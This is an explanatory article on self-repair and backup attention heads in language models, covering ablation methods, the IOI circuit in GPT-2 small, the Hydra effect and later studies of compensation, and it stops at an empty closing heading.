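# Self-repair and backup components in language models, and what they do to circuit findings

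## What do ablation, circuit and faithfulness mean?

Self-repair in a language model is the partial recovery of an output after a researcher switches off one of the parts that produced it. This is a problem for mechanistic interpretability, the field that explains a neural network's behaviour by the workings of its internal parts, because switching a part off is one of the main ways researchers learn what it does. If the output barely changes, the part may have contributed little, or other parts may have made up for its loss, and researchers can't tell which from the output alone.

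### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. At every token position it keeps a running sum called the residual stream. Each layer takes the sum so far as its input and adds its own output to it. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, layer i performs the update

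r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r is the residual stream, a the output of the layer's attention block and m the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

The attention block consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. Heads move information between token positions. Each head computes a weight for every position up to the current one, then uses those weights to add transformed information from these positions to the current position's stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons, whose outputs also add up. A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron. Much of the early work used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

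After the last layer, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its overall size (the final normalization), then multiplies the result by a matrix to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that if a researcher holds the divisor at its value from the intact run, the logit of any token is a sum with one term per component, and each term is that component's own contribution. In a real ablation the divisor also changes a little, because it depends on the whole stream.

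### The IOI task

Much of the evidence on self-repair comes from studying a single sentence pattern. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", a task they called indirect object identification (IOI). The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject. One can solve the task by listing the names, dropping the one that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects.

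The usual score is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a component that raises the logits of all names equally. A difference of d means that the right name is e^d times as likely as the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged a difference of 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many words other than the two names can follow.

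*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) still uses the task, with the same sentences and score, on models of up to 12 billion parameters, roughly a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small.

### Three ways to switch a component off

Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the prompt at hand. If A(x) is the component's output on prompt x, the standard replacements, which Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, set side by side, are:

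- zero ablation: A = 0
- mean ablation: A = the average of A(x′) over a set of prompts x′
- resample ablation: A = A(x′) for another prompt x′, drawn at random

Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset, so removing it can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the task. They also found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation keeps the average output and removes only what varies from prompt to prompt.

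The information that mean ablation removes depends on which prompts are averaged. Every IOI prompt contains one name twice, so an average over IOI prompts would preserve the information that some name is a duplicate, which is half the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over prompts with three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". They also averaged within each template to preserve grammatical information.

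Resample ablation also keeps what is constant across the prompts and removes what varies, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. But it replaces what varies with information from another prompt. The inserted value is therefore one that the component really produces, whereas an average may not match its output on any actual prompt. The results are noisy, however. McGrath and colleagues found that the effect differed substantially from one replacement to the next, so they used 15 alternative prompts.

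### Direct effect, total effect and self-repair

A component can help an answer along by adding to the answer's logit itself, or by supplying information that later components use. The direct effect covers only the former: it is what the component's own output adds to the answer's score while all later components keep their original outputs. Only components at the final token position can have one, because anything computed earlier in the sentence needs a later head to carry it forward. The total effect is the change in the output when a researcher ablates the component and lets everything after it recompute. With Y for the answer's score, the two measurements are

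change in direct effect = Y(component ablated, all others as in the intact run) − Y(intact)

total effect = Y(component ablated, later components recompute) − Y(intact)

McGrath and colleagues found that, for most of the layers and prompts they measured, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the loss of the direct contribution alone. They had expected it to be larger, because ablation removes the direct contribution and may also break later components that depended on it. This result made self-repair a subject of study in its own right.

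Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a definition:

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the ablated head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 3 to the answer's logit, but ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−3) = 2.4 logits. This calculation assumes that the replacement output has no direct effect of its own, which Rushing and Nanda find is nearly true when that output comes from unrelated text.

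Gupta and colleagues measured self-repair after damaging heads instead of deleting them. They took ten heads that retrieve the correct name in Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and rounded their weights to 4-bit precision. The heads' direct contribution to the IOI logit difference fell by 1.70, but the model's final logit difference fell by only 0.54, so the rest of the model restored 1.16, about two thirds of the loss. They chose a poor rounding scheme to make the damage visible, so the figures illustrate how to calculate self-repair but don't indicate how well a carefully compressed model performs.

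Self-repair in this sense is a net quantity. The 2.4 logits in the example could come from later components that together gained 2.4, or from some that gained 3.4 while others lost 1 because the ablation disrupted their input. Self-repair can also exceed the original direct effect, which means the ablation raised the answer's score. It can be negative for a head that supported the answer, and Rushing and Nanda classify this as downstream breakage rather than repair.

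### Circuits and the tests they must pass

A circuit is a subset of a model's components that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. The IOI circuit of Wang and colleagues contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, sorted into seven classes. Among them are heads that copy the remaining name to the output and backup heads that take on this job only once the usual heads are gone. To run a circuit on its own, a researcher ablates the components outside it. (Wang and colleagues ablated only heads and left the MLP layers in place.)

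Let M be the full model, C the circuit, and F(X) the average logit difference when only the components in X are left running. F(M∖K) is the model's score after ablating a set of components K. Wang and colleagues proposed three tests.

**Faithfulness** requires that the circuit perform about as well as the model, so that

|F(M) − F(C)| is small.

For the IOI circuit the gap was 0.46 out of 3.56, which means that the circuit kept 87% of the performance. Later papers usually report the share itself, often after subtracting the score F(∅) that remains when everything is ablated. Arora and colleagues use

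faithfulness = [F(C) − F(∅)] / [F(M) − F(∅)]

with 1 as the ideal. The ratio can pass 1. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies the tests of Wang and colleagues to a newly described circuit, reports a set of 189 heads that did better alone than the intact model did. In such a case the ablated remainder must, on balance, have been pulling the score down.

Faithfulness has an obvious gap, and Wang and colleagues show it with a toy model. Two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, run in parallel, and either one suffices for the right answer. C₁ alone is perfectly faithful, yet an explanation that lists only C₁ has missed half of the mechanism. **Completeness** closes the gap by requiring that circuit and model stay alike under the same damage:

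for every subset K of C, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small.

Suppose C₁ is the proposed circuit in the toy model, and we ablate all of it. Nothing is left of the circuit, but the model still has C₂ and performs as before, so the two scores differ. Checking every subset is difficult because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million of them. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets that a greedy search picked to maximize the gap. Only the greedy search found large gaps.

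**Minimality** guards against padding. Each component v in the circuit has to make a difference in at least one setting:

for every v in C there is a set K, drawn from the rest of C, such that |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

The set K accounts for redundancy. Removing a piece of C₁ from the combined circuit C₁ ∪ C₂ doesn't reduce performance while C₂ is running, but it does once C₂ has been ablated. Every component in the IOI circuit passed with a difference of at least 1% of the original score, which is a low threshold.

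"Completeness" has since acquired another meaning. Arora and colleagues ablate the whole circuit once and report the share of performance that remains, so 0 is the best result. This checks only the case K = C. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report the share lost, which they call "kill", with 1 as the target. They want this number reported alongside faithfulness because a faithful circuit can support the behaviour even if the intact model doesn't depend on it. That is a fair reason, but ablating the whole circuit once doesn't test whether the circuit and model respond alike to partial damage, which the 2022 definition was meant to capture.

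### Noising and denoising

Ablation disrupts parts of a run in which the model succeeds, while the reverse experiment restores parts of a run in which it fails. The two can give different results about which components matter. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes both as copying values between runs on a clean prompt and a corrupted one, which is a similar prompt altered to change the model's behaviour.

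In noising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and saves the component's output, then runs the clean prompt with the saved output in place of the original and observes what breaks. Resample ablation is noising under another name. In denoising, the saved output comes from the clean prompt and goes into the corrupted run, and the researcher observes what comes back. Vaidyanathan and colleagues write the two as differences. For a set of components S, a clean prompt a and a corrupted prompt a′, let Y(a, S(a′)) be the score on prompt a when S has the outputs it would have on a′. Then

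noising effect = Y(a, S(a)) − Y(a, S(a′))

denoising effect = Y(a′, S(a)) − Y(a′, S(a′))

A large noising effect indicates that the behaviour depends on S, while a large denoising effect indicates that restoring S is enough to bring the behaviour back. Neither implies the other, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why with logic gates. If the output needs both A and B, noising either one breaks it, but denoising A alone doesn't restore it because B is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, denoising either one restores the output, but noising A alone doesn't change it because B is still intact. A component with a working backup is close to the second case, so noising components one at a time will underestimate its importance.

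Denoising can miss components too. A late component's clean output already reflects the clean outputs of everything before it, so restoring it alone can bring back the whole behaviour and leave the earlier steps undetected.

The choice of corrupted prompt also affects which components an experiment finds. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" in the IOI sentence makes "John" the right answer but leaves the opening clause unchanged, so the experiment finds components that track which name is the indirect object. It misses components that only register that a name comes next. Replacing all the names with three different ones changes more at once, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such broad changes for confirming a whole circuit.

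Researchers can measure faithfulness by noising everything outside the circuit or by denoising the circuit inside a corrupted run. Miller and colleagues caution that these are different tests, because in a corrupted run the restored signal can also travel along connections outside the circuit. Nobody knows the true circuit in a trained language model, so researchers can't check which result is right. Some researchers therefore use testbeds, which are small models they build or train so that they know the true circuit in advance.

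## What are backup heads, and how were they found?

Backup heads are attention heads that contribute more to the right answer when a researcher ablates the heads that normally support it. Wang and colleagues were surprised to find them in 2022 while checking whether their circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task was complete.

### The circuit before the knockout

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for the heads that change the answer's logits directly, then for the heads that influence those, and so on down the layers. At each step they used path patching, which isolates one head's effect along a chosen route. To measure a head's effect on the output, they ran the model on an IOI prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and saved every head's output in both runs. Then they ran the IOI prompt again, replacing the tested head's output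 with the one saved from the three-name prompt and holding all the other heads at their saved IOI outputs. Any change in the logit difference therefore had to come from the tested head, either directly or through the MLP layers, which were free to recompute.

Three heads in the late layers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, strongly raised the logit difference. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head within it, both counted from zero.) At the final word "to", these heads place on average 59% of their attention on "Mary", and they copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues, who called them name movers, tested the copying by simulating perfect attention to a single name. That name was among the head's five top-scoring tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.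 *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) later classified all five heads the same way from their weights alone.

The name movers prefer "Mary" to "John" because of four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John"). These heads turn the name movers' attention away from "John" by means of two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which one or both signals were wrong. The results roughly followed

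logit difference ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

where P is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is inverted, and T is 1 for the right name signal, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for an inverted one. With both signals inverted, the model favoured "John" by 3.16, nearly as strongly as it had favoured "Mary" before.

The position signal starts in earlier heads that detect the repeated name. By the end of this search, the circuit had 18 heads in six classes:

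| Class | Heads | Role in the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", use that copied information to signal the repetition by another route |
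| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the final "to", turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |

### Removing all the name movers at once

Each class of heads had several members doing much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked for copies they had missed by mean-ablating all three name movers together. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads were the main source of direct support for "Mary".

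When they repeated the path patching in the damaged model, heads that had contributed only slightly to the right answer were now the main contributors. The negative name movers opposed the answer less, and one of them, 10.7, now supported it. The first round of path patching couldn't have revealed this, because it measured each head's contribution while the name movers were still working.

Wang and colleagues took eight heads from the new ranking and called them backup name movers: 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2 and 11.9. These brought the circuit to its full size of 26 heads. The researchers kept only heads that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2%, a threshold they describe as arbitrary, so they left out some S-inhibition heads that also supported the answer directly after the knockout. They say the exact choice makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.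 They could not explain why the model compensates, though they suspected dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

The MLP layers may have some redundancy too. Ablating any single MLP layer after the first left the model good at the task, but ablating all of them together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Backup among the layers would explain this, but so would many small disruptions adding up, and Wang and colleagues left the question open.

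### What the eight heads do in the intact model

The word "backup" suggests a head that does nothing until it is needed. Wang and colleagues looked at the eight heads before the knockout and found them active in various ways:

- 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers: they attend to "Mary" and copy it.
- 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to "Mary" and the first "John", and copy both.
- 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises the logit of "John".
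- 9.7 attends to the second "John" and seems to track the subjects of clauses.

Wang and colleagues describe head 9.7 inconsistently. They write in the main text that it copies the subject's name, but in an appendix that it "writes negatively". Copying "John" would work against the right answer, while lowering the logit for "John" would help. They say they did not study these differences thoroughly.

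Outside the task, on sequences of 100 random tokens repeated once, most of the name movers, negative name movers and backup heads also affected the logit of the token that came next in the repetition. Many of the backup heads therefore seem to normally help predict text from context, even when no name mover has been ablated.

A head's behaviour in the intact model also poorly predicts how much it matters once other heads have been removed. In their minimality test, Wang and colleagues ran the circuit alone and removed heads one after another. With the three name movers gone, the circuit scored 2.11. Removing 10.10, 10.6, 10.2, 10.1, 11.2 and 9.7 in that order lowered the score to 1.88, 1.65, 1.49, 1.37, 0.95 and 0.81. Removing 11.2, which favours "John" in the intact model, caused the largest drop, 0.42. The order matters, since each head is tested in a more damaged circuit than the one before.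 Oddly, removing the name mover 9.6 after 9.9 and 10.0 raised the score from 1.91 to 2.11.

### Which completeness tests the circuit passed

The backup heads are a real example of the redundancy that the completeness criterion is meant to detect. If a circuit includes the name movers but not their backups, ablating the name movers ruins the circuit but barely affects the full model.

Wang and colleagues built such a circuit for comparison. Its 13 heads were the name movers, the S-inhibition heads, the previous-token heads, two induction heads and two duplicate-token heads. It left out the backups and the negative name movers. Its score came within 0.1 of the full model's, whereas the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46, so the smaller circuit looks better on faithfulness alone. But when they knocked out random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, the 13-head circuit failed quickly and did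 much worse than the full model.

The 26-head circuit passed both tests but failed the greedy search. At each step, the search drew ten of the circuit's heads at random and removed the one that changed the circuit's score most. After ten runs, Wang and colleagues kept the sets of removed heads that gave the largest gaps between circuit and model. The worst gap was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, and the 13-head circuit did about equally badly. One of the sets consists of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mix heads from different classes, they don't indicate which part of the mechanism is missing.

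Adding the backup heads corrected the circuit's account of what happens when a whole class of heads fails, but its 26 heads still don't reproduce the model's responses to some other combinations of damage. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit fails their most challenging tests.

### The knockout measured again

GPT-2 small on the IOI task is still the only setting with documented backup heads, so Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Conditional Co-Ablation* to test a method for finding such heads. They repeated the knockout on four random samples of 96 prompts each. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29.

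They also measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference before and after:

| | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Final logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 |

The columns don't add up exactly because the MLP layers and the input embedding also contribute. The model lost 2.52 logits of direct support but ended up only 0.28 lower, so self-repair restored 2.24, or 89% of the loss. Gong and colleagues attribute the small loss to the eight backups, but by their own figures the backups gained 1.11, only about half of the amount restored. The remaining heads together gained 1.17. Judging by the earlier knockout, this was partly because the negative name movers opposed the correct answer less.

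The backups also contributed 0.57 in the intact model. One of them, head 10.6, contributed 0.07 there and 0.21 after the name movers were removed. The backups respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues scaled down the name movers' outputs in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' outputs rose at every step, reaching 15% above normal at full removal.

A head's direct contribution can rise without the model depending on that rise. To test for dependence, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and kept the eight backups from responding by holding their outputs at the values from the intact model. The loss was 0.57 logits larger than when the backups could respond. Their response therefore does support the answer, but by less than the 1.11 logits that their direct contributions suggest. Compensation by heads in later layers may explain part of the difference.

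Comparing the damage from removing heads together and separately shows the redundancy most directly. The effects of removing each of the three name movers on its own add up to 0.30, and removing them together has an effect of 0.28. For the eight backups, the figures are 0.37 and 0.30. But removing all eleven heads together has an effect of 1.30, which is 1.9 times the 0.67 sum of their separate effects. Random sets of the same size showed no such excess. An experimenter who ablated one group at a time would rate the backups as slightly more important than the name movers, although the name movers contribute more than four times as much directly.

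Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the logit difference remained, and accuracy on the task was still 71%. Other components must also support the answer, and some of them may belong on the list of backups. In a separate check, Gong and colleagues looked for heads in the intact model that attend to the right name and copy it but contribute little. They found five. Three were on the 2022 list, and two, 11.1 and 11.6, were not. As a group, the five contributed more to the repair than comparable heads.

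### Why the loss was 5% in one study and 11% in the other

In the newer study, the score fell by 0.28 from 2.57, or 11%, about twice the 5% loss that Wang and colleagues reported. The two results are closer in logits, since 5% of 3.56 is about 0.18. Part of the difference in percentages comes from the newer study's lower starting score, since a loss of 0.18 would be 7% of 2.57.

The starting scores differ because the two studies used different prompts. Wang and colleagues used 15 templates and varied which name comes first. Gong and colleagues used a single template, "When A and B went to the place, B gave an object to", in which the correct name always comes first. Their results also vary between runs. In another experiment with the same knockout, the logit difference fell by 9%, from 2.58 to 2.36.

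The studies also used different ablations, mean ablation for Wang and colleagues and zero ablation for Gong and colleagues. Zero ablation may have done some extra damage unrelated to the choice between "Mary" and "John". Gong and colleagues tried mean ablation when testing their search method but don't report the knockout's logit difference with it, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the ablation and how much from the prompts. Both studies can be right about their own setting, and in both the model kept roughly nine tenths of its score or more.

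### Backup heads after fine-tuning

All these results are for GPT-2 small as OpenAI released it. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained the model further on 6,360 IOI sentences and traced the circuit again at several stages. The logit difference rose to 11.56 after three passes through the data and to 26.83 after a hundred. The circuit kept its mechanisms, but its existing heads became stronger and it gained new heads with the same functions.

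The fine-tuned model still had backup heads. When Chhabra and colleagues knocked out name mover 9.9, other heads again compensated. But some former backups had become name movers. The clearest example is head 10.10, which after three passes attended to and copied the right name as a name mover does. Its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 with no other head ablated. A list of backup heads made for one set of weights may therefore not hold after further training.

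Self-repair for head 9.9 also grew steadily during the training, until the trend changed abruptly. Chhabra and colleagues suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads explain the increase, but they did not test this. They also tested their circuits for completeness only by removing whole classes of heads. The original 26-head circuit passed that test but failed the stricter greedy search.

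Backup heads did not preserve the behaviour when fine-tuning targeted it directly. Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on sentences that ended in a random name instead of the right one. The name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, and the backups were damaged too. The damage came from the S-inhibition heads, which sit earlier in the model and now turned attention away from both names. By contrast, knocking out the name movers leaves the S-inhibition heads intact, so the backups can still use their signals. Retraining on the correct sentences restored a circuit close to the original, with a faithfulness of 95%.

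## How widespread is self-repair in trained language models?

The backup heads in GPT-2 small were found in just one setting, where a small model completed sentences from a handful of templates. Later studies looked for self-repair in larger models and in ordinary text. Most measured the total response of everything downstream of the damage, so they are better evidence of how often self-repair happens than of which heads produce it.

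### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a 7-billion-parameter model with the same design as the company's Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a dataset of factual statements built to test methods for editing a model's knowledge. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to supply the object, "baseball".

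They measured each layer's importance in two ways, using the token that the intact model ranked first. For the unembedding measure, they passed the layer's output through the model's final normalization and output matrix and took that token's logit. This is the layer's direct effect when the normalization divisor is held fixed. The ablation measure is the layer's total effect, calculated as the change in the token's logit after resample ablation, averaged over 15 alternative prompts. For both measures, they subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary, because raising every logit equally doesn't change the model's probabilities.

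For most layers and prompts, ablation unexpectedly showed a smaller effect than the other measure, even though it also deprives later layers of information. The two measures were poorly correlated except in the late layers, so a layer that looked important on one could look unimportant on the other.

A toy model illustrates how a component can have a direct effect but no total effect. Let u be the input, let one component output x, which equals u in the intact model, and let a later component add f:

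y = x + f(x, u)

McGrath and colleagues give two choices of f that leave y unchanged when a researcher sets x to 0:

- erasure: f = −x
- self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

With erasure, the later component cancels whatever the earlier one adds, so y is 0 before and after the ablation. With self-repair in their narrower sense, the later component contributes only when x is missing, so y is u before and after. The ablation raises the later component's contribution by u in both cases, from −u to 0 with erasure and from 0 to u with narrow self-repair. Both therefore count as self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's later definition, which depends only on the amount restored.

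In the real model, the DeepMind team recorded every layer's direct effect for a prompt, ablated one attention layer, and recorded the direct effects again. In their main example, they ablated attention layer 18. Its contribution fell to about zero on average, and attention layer 20 contributed substantially more than in the intact model. The other attention layers hardly changed. The team named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many of the later MLP layers had been lowering the token's logit, and they lowered it less with layer 18 ablated.

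McGrath and colleagues call these examples "largely anecdotal", so they repeated the procedure for every layer and every prompt. For each ablation they added up the changes downstream:

compensation = sum over all later attention and MLP layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

They then compared this sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer across the 1,209 prompts. If compensation is systematic, it should be larger on prompts where the layer had contributed more. The slope of a fitted line gives the share of that effect that the model restores.

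The relation was strong only at intermediate depths. Early attention layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so there was little for later layers to restore. The last layers had a direct effect but few layers after them to compensate. The best fit came at layer 23 of 32, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. The slope was below 1 at every layer past 13, so compensation was incomplete even where the fit was close. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the model restored about 70% of the lost logit on average. If a layer there added 1 logit to the answer, ablating it would lower the answer's logit by about 0.3.

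The 70% includes the responses of both attention and MLP layers, in proportions that changed with depth. Changes in attention mattered more after early ablations, but by layer 22 the MLP response predicted the compensation better. Compensation was most regular at layer 23, where almost all of it came from MLP layers and very little from later attention layers, so the 92% is weak evidence for the Hydra effect itself.

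Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training causes backup behaviour, but DeepMind trained this model without dropout and it still shows self-repair. McGrath and colleagues say that this disproves the hypothesis. It shows that self-repair can arise without dropout, though dropout could still add to it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest instead that training may occasionally break parts of a network and so favour networks that can cope with the loss, but they did not test this.

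These results come from one model on one kind of prompt. The team also ablated whole attention layers, each with many heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether ablating a single head would cause the same response.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda examined individual heads on a much wider range of text. Their main experiment ran Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on one million tokens of The Pile, its training data. They resample-ablated each head separately, replacing its output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the logit of the actual next token. They repeated the measurement on other Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and, with less text, Llama-7B.

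For each head, they compared the average direct effect with the average change in the logit when the head was ablated. For many heads in Pythia-1B, ablation lowered the logit by less than the head's direct effect. This was true even of heads in the last layer. Pythia-1B runs the attention and MLP blocks of each layer side by side, so no head or MLP layer comes after these heads, and only the final normalization can compensate for their ablation.

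A typical head has a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so averages over all tokens are a poor guide to what it does on those few. Rushing and Nanda therefore also looked at the 2% of tokens on which each head had its largest direct effect (20,000 tokens per head in a sample of a million). On these tokens, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, across model sizes and families. The amount differed widely between heads, even within the same layer.

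Rushing and Nanda found self-repair mainly in later layers, partly because of how they measured it. A head that supplies information to later heads may add almost nothing directly to the answer's logit, so their method has no lost contribution to count as restored. The model could still compensate for losing that information, for example if another head supplied it. Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation of the work.

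They give no overall figure for how much the models restore. They write that differences between heads immediately falsify a claim such as "the direct effects of all late layer heads are self-repaired by 70%". The 70% from the Chinchilla model is compatible with this because it is an average for whole layers at middle depth on factual prompts, but it can't serve as a correction factor for individual heads.

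Even for a single head, the restored share is hard to average across tokens. If the head adds 0.01 to the logit and the rest of the model gains 0.1 after the ablation, the restored share is 1,000%, and a few tokens like this can dominate the average. Restricting the sample to tokens with a large direct effect helps. Capping each token's share between 0 and 100% also helps, but it makes the average ambiguous. An average of 30% could mean that the model restores 30% on every token, or everything on three tokens in ten and nothing on the others. Rushing and Nanda raise this ambiguity about the only share they estimate, the contribution of the final normalization. They found that repair was incomplete on average and that ablating a head still caused a small but noticeable loss.

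Self-repair also varied widely from token to token. They plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 appeared to be repaired on average, but the amount restored differed greatly between tokens. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the size of the direct effect did not clearly indicate how much damage ablation would do. This is more surprising for 20.14, which often has a substantial direct effect, and they suggest that the model may restore nearly all of it. They chose the four heads by hand, so the plots show how irregular self-repair can be but not how many heads behave this way.

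Rushing and Nanda expected cleaner results from removing single heads than from removing whole layers, because they thought removing a layer was too drastic. But their results were noisier than the best fits in the Chinchilla study, and some of this noise may come from the method. The DeepMind team averaged over 15 replacements per prompt, whereas Rushing and Nanda describe replacing a head's output with its output on one other text. Ordinary text is also far more varied than a set of factual prompts with the same structure.

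On some tokens, the rest of the model increased its contribution to the correct token's logit by more than the ablated head had contributed, so ablation raised that logit. From the ablation result alone, one would conclude that the head had been lowering it. Rushing and Nanda found no rule that predicts where this overcorrection happens, but the choice of ablation can contribute to it. In Pythia-160M, zero ablation of a last-layer head raised the correct token's logit on some tokens where the head had been raising it. Only the final normalization could have changed in response to the ablation, as in Pythia-1B.

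Some heads may have little or no backup. Rushing and Nanda informally observed that previous-token heads and induction heads don't seem to be repaired. (Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat what followed it.) They speculate that models may have dedicated heads for these basic operations because every prompt may need them. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, reports a result that fits this but doesn't test it directly. Using only the weights, he grouped heads by how closely the outputs of some match the inputs of others. One group contained all five induction heads and two of the three name movers, and ablating it destroyed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from earlier text. Heads outside the group therefore did not make up for the loss, but the ablation would also have removed any backups inside it.

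### A search that found no backup

Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, looked directly for a backup circuit and did not find one. They studied how models use a verb to predict whether the next noun will be a person or a thing. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a person such as an engineer is likely, whereas after "The bridge was flooded by the", a storm is more likely. Their score was the average logit of 400 to 450 nouns for people minus the average logit of a similar number of nouns for things. They tested GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B. They kept only the sentence pairs for which the model's preference was right for both verbs, a little under half.

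Their circuits consist of connections between components. They used gradients to estimate how much the score would change if each connection carried its value from the other sentence in the pair, and ranked the connections by this estimate. They then copied the values of the top-ranked connections from the "inspected" run into the "flooded" run. Faithfulness here is the share of the score difference between the two runs that the copying restored.

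Each model's circuit was the smallest set of connections tested that reached 85%. It contained 1.74% of the connections in Qwen and between 7% and 13% in the other three models.

To look for a backup, they deleted the whole circuit and ran the same search on the remaining connections. In a milder version, they deleted only the 20 highest-ranked connections. The table gives the best faithfulness that either search achieved with any number of connections they tried and, for comparison, the faithfulness of the full model with only those 20 connections deleted.

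| Model | Full model, top 20 ablated | Best new circuit, top 20 deleted | Best new circuit, whole circuit deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.000433 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 | 0.000183 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.000066 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.000029 |

With the whole circuit deleted, the best replacement restored 0.0433% of the difference. The milder version still restored only 2% to 6%.

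The full-model results are more direct evidence about self-repair because the rest of the network was free to respond. Ablating 20 connections removed at least 94% of the difference between the two sentences in every model, while ablating other sets of 20 highly ranked connections left at least 58% of it. In the IOI task, by contrast, GPT-2 small kept roughly nine tenths of its score after losing all three name movers. How well the same model compensates can therefore vary greatly depending on which parts are ablated.

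Punzo and colleagues conclude that their method can find no strong, compact backup circuit on these prompts. They acknowledge that a backup could still exist but depend on many more connections, or be detectable only with different sentences or a different score.

The position of the deleted connections is another reason for caution. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the input to the first MLP layer. That layer adds little directly to the final score, and the strongest direct contributions come from later MLP layers, so the first layer seems mainly to prepare information about the verb for the later ones. Cutting its input may remove information that both the primary components and any backups need. The IOI backups could take over because the S-inhibition heads were still supplying the signals they use. A comparable test for animacy would ablate the late MLP layers that favour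 the right kind of noun and leave the earlier steps intact.

Deleting the whole circuit can also hide backups, because a circuit large enough to restore 85% of the difference may already contain them. The 26-head IOI circuit includes eight backup heads, and a search that began by deleting all 26 would not find them. The animacy results are therefore good evidence against a second, independent circuit of similar size, but they don't show whether components within the circuit can replace one another.

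### How common self-repair is

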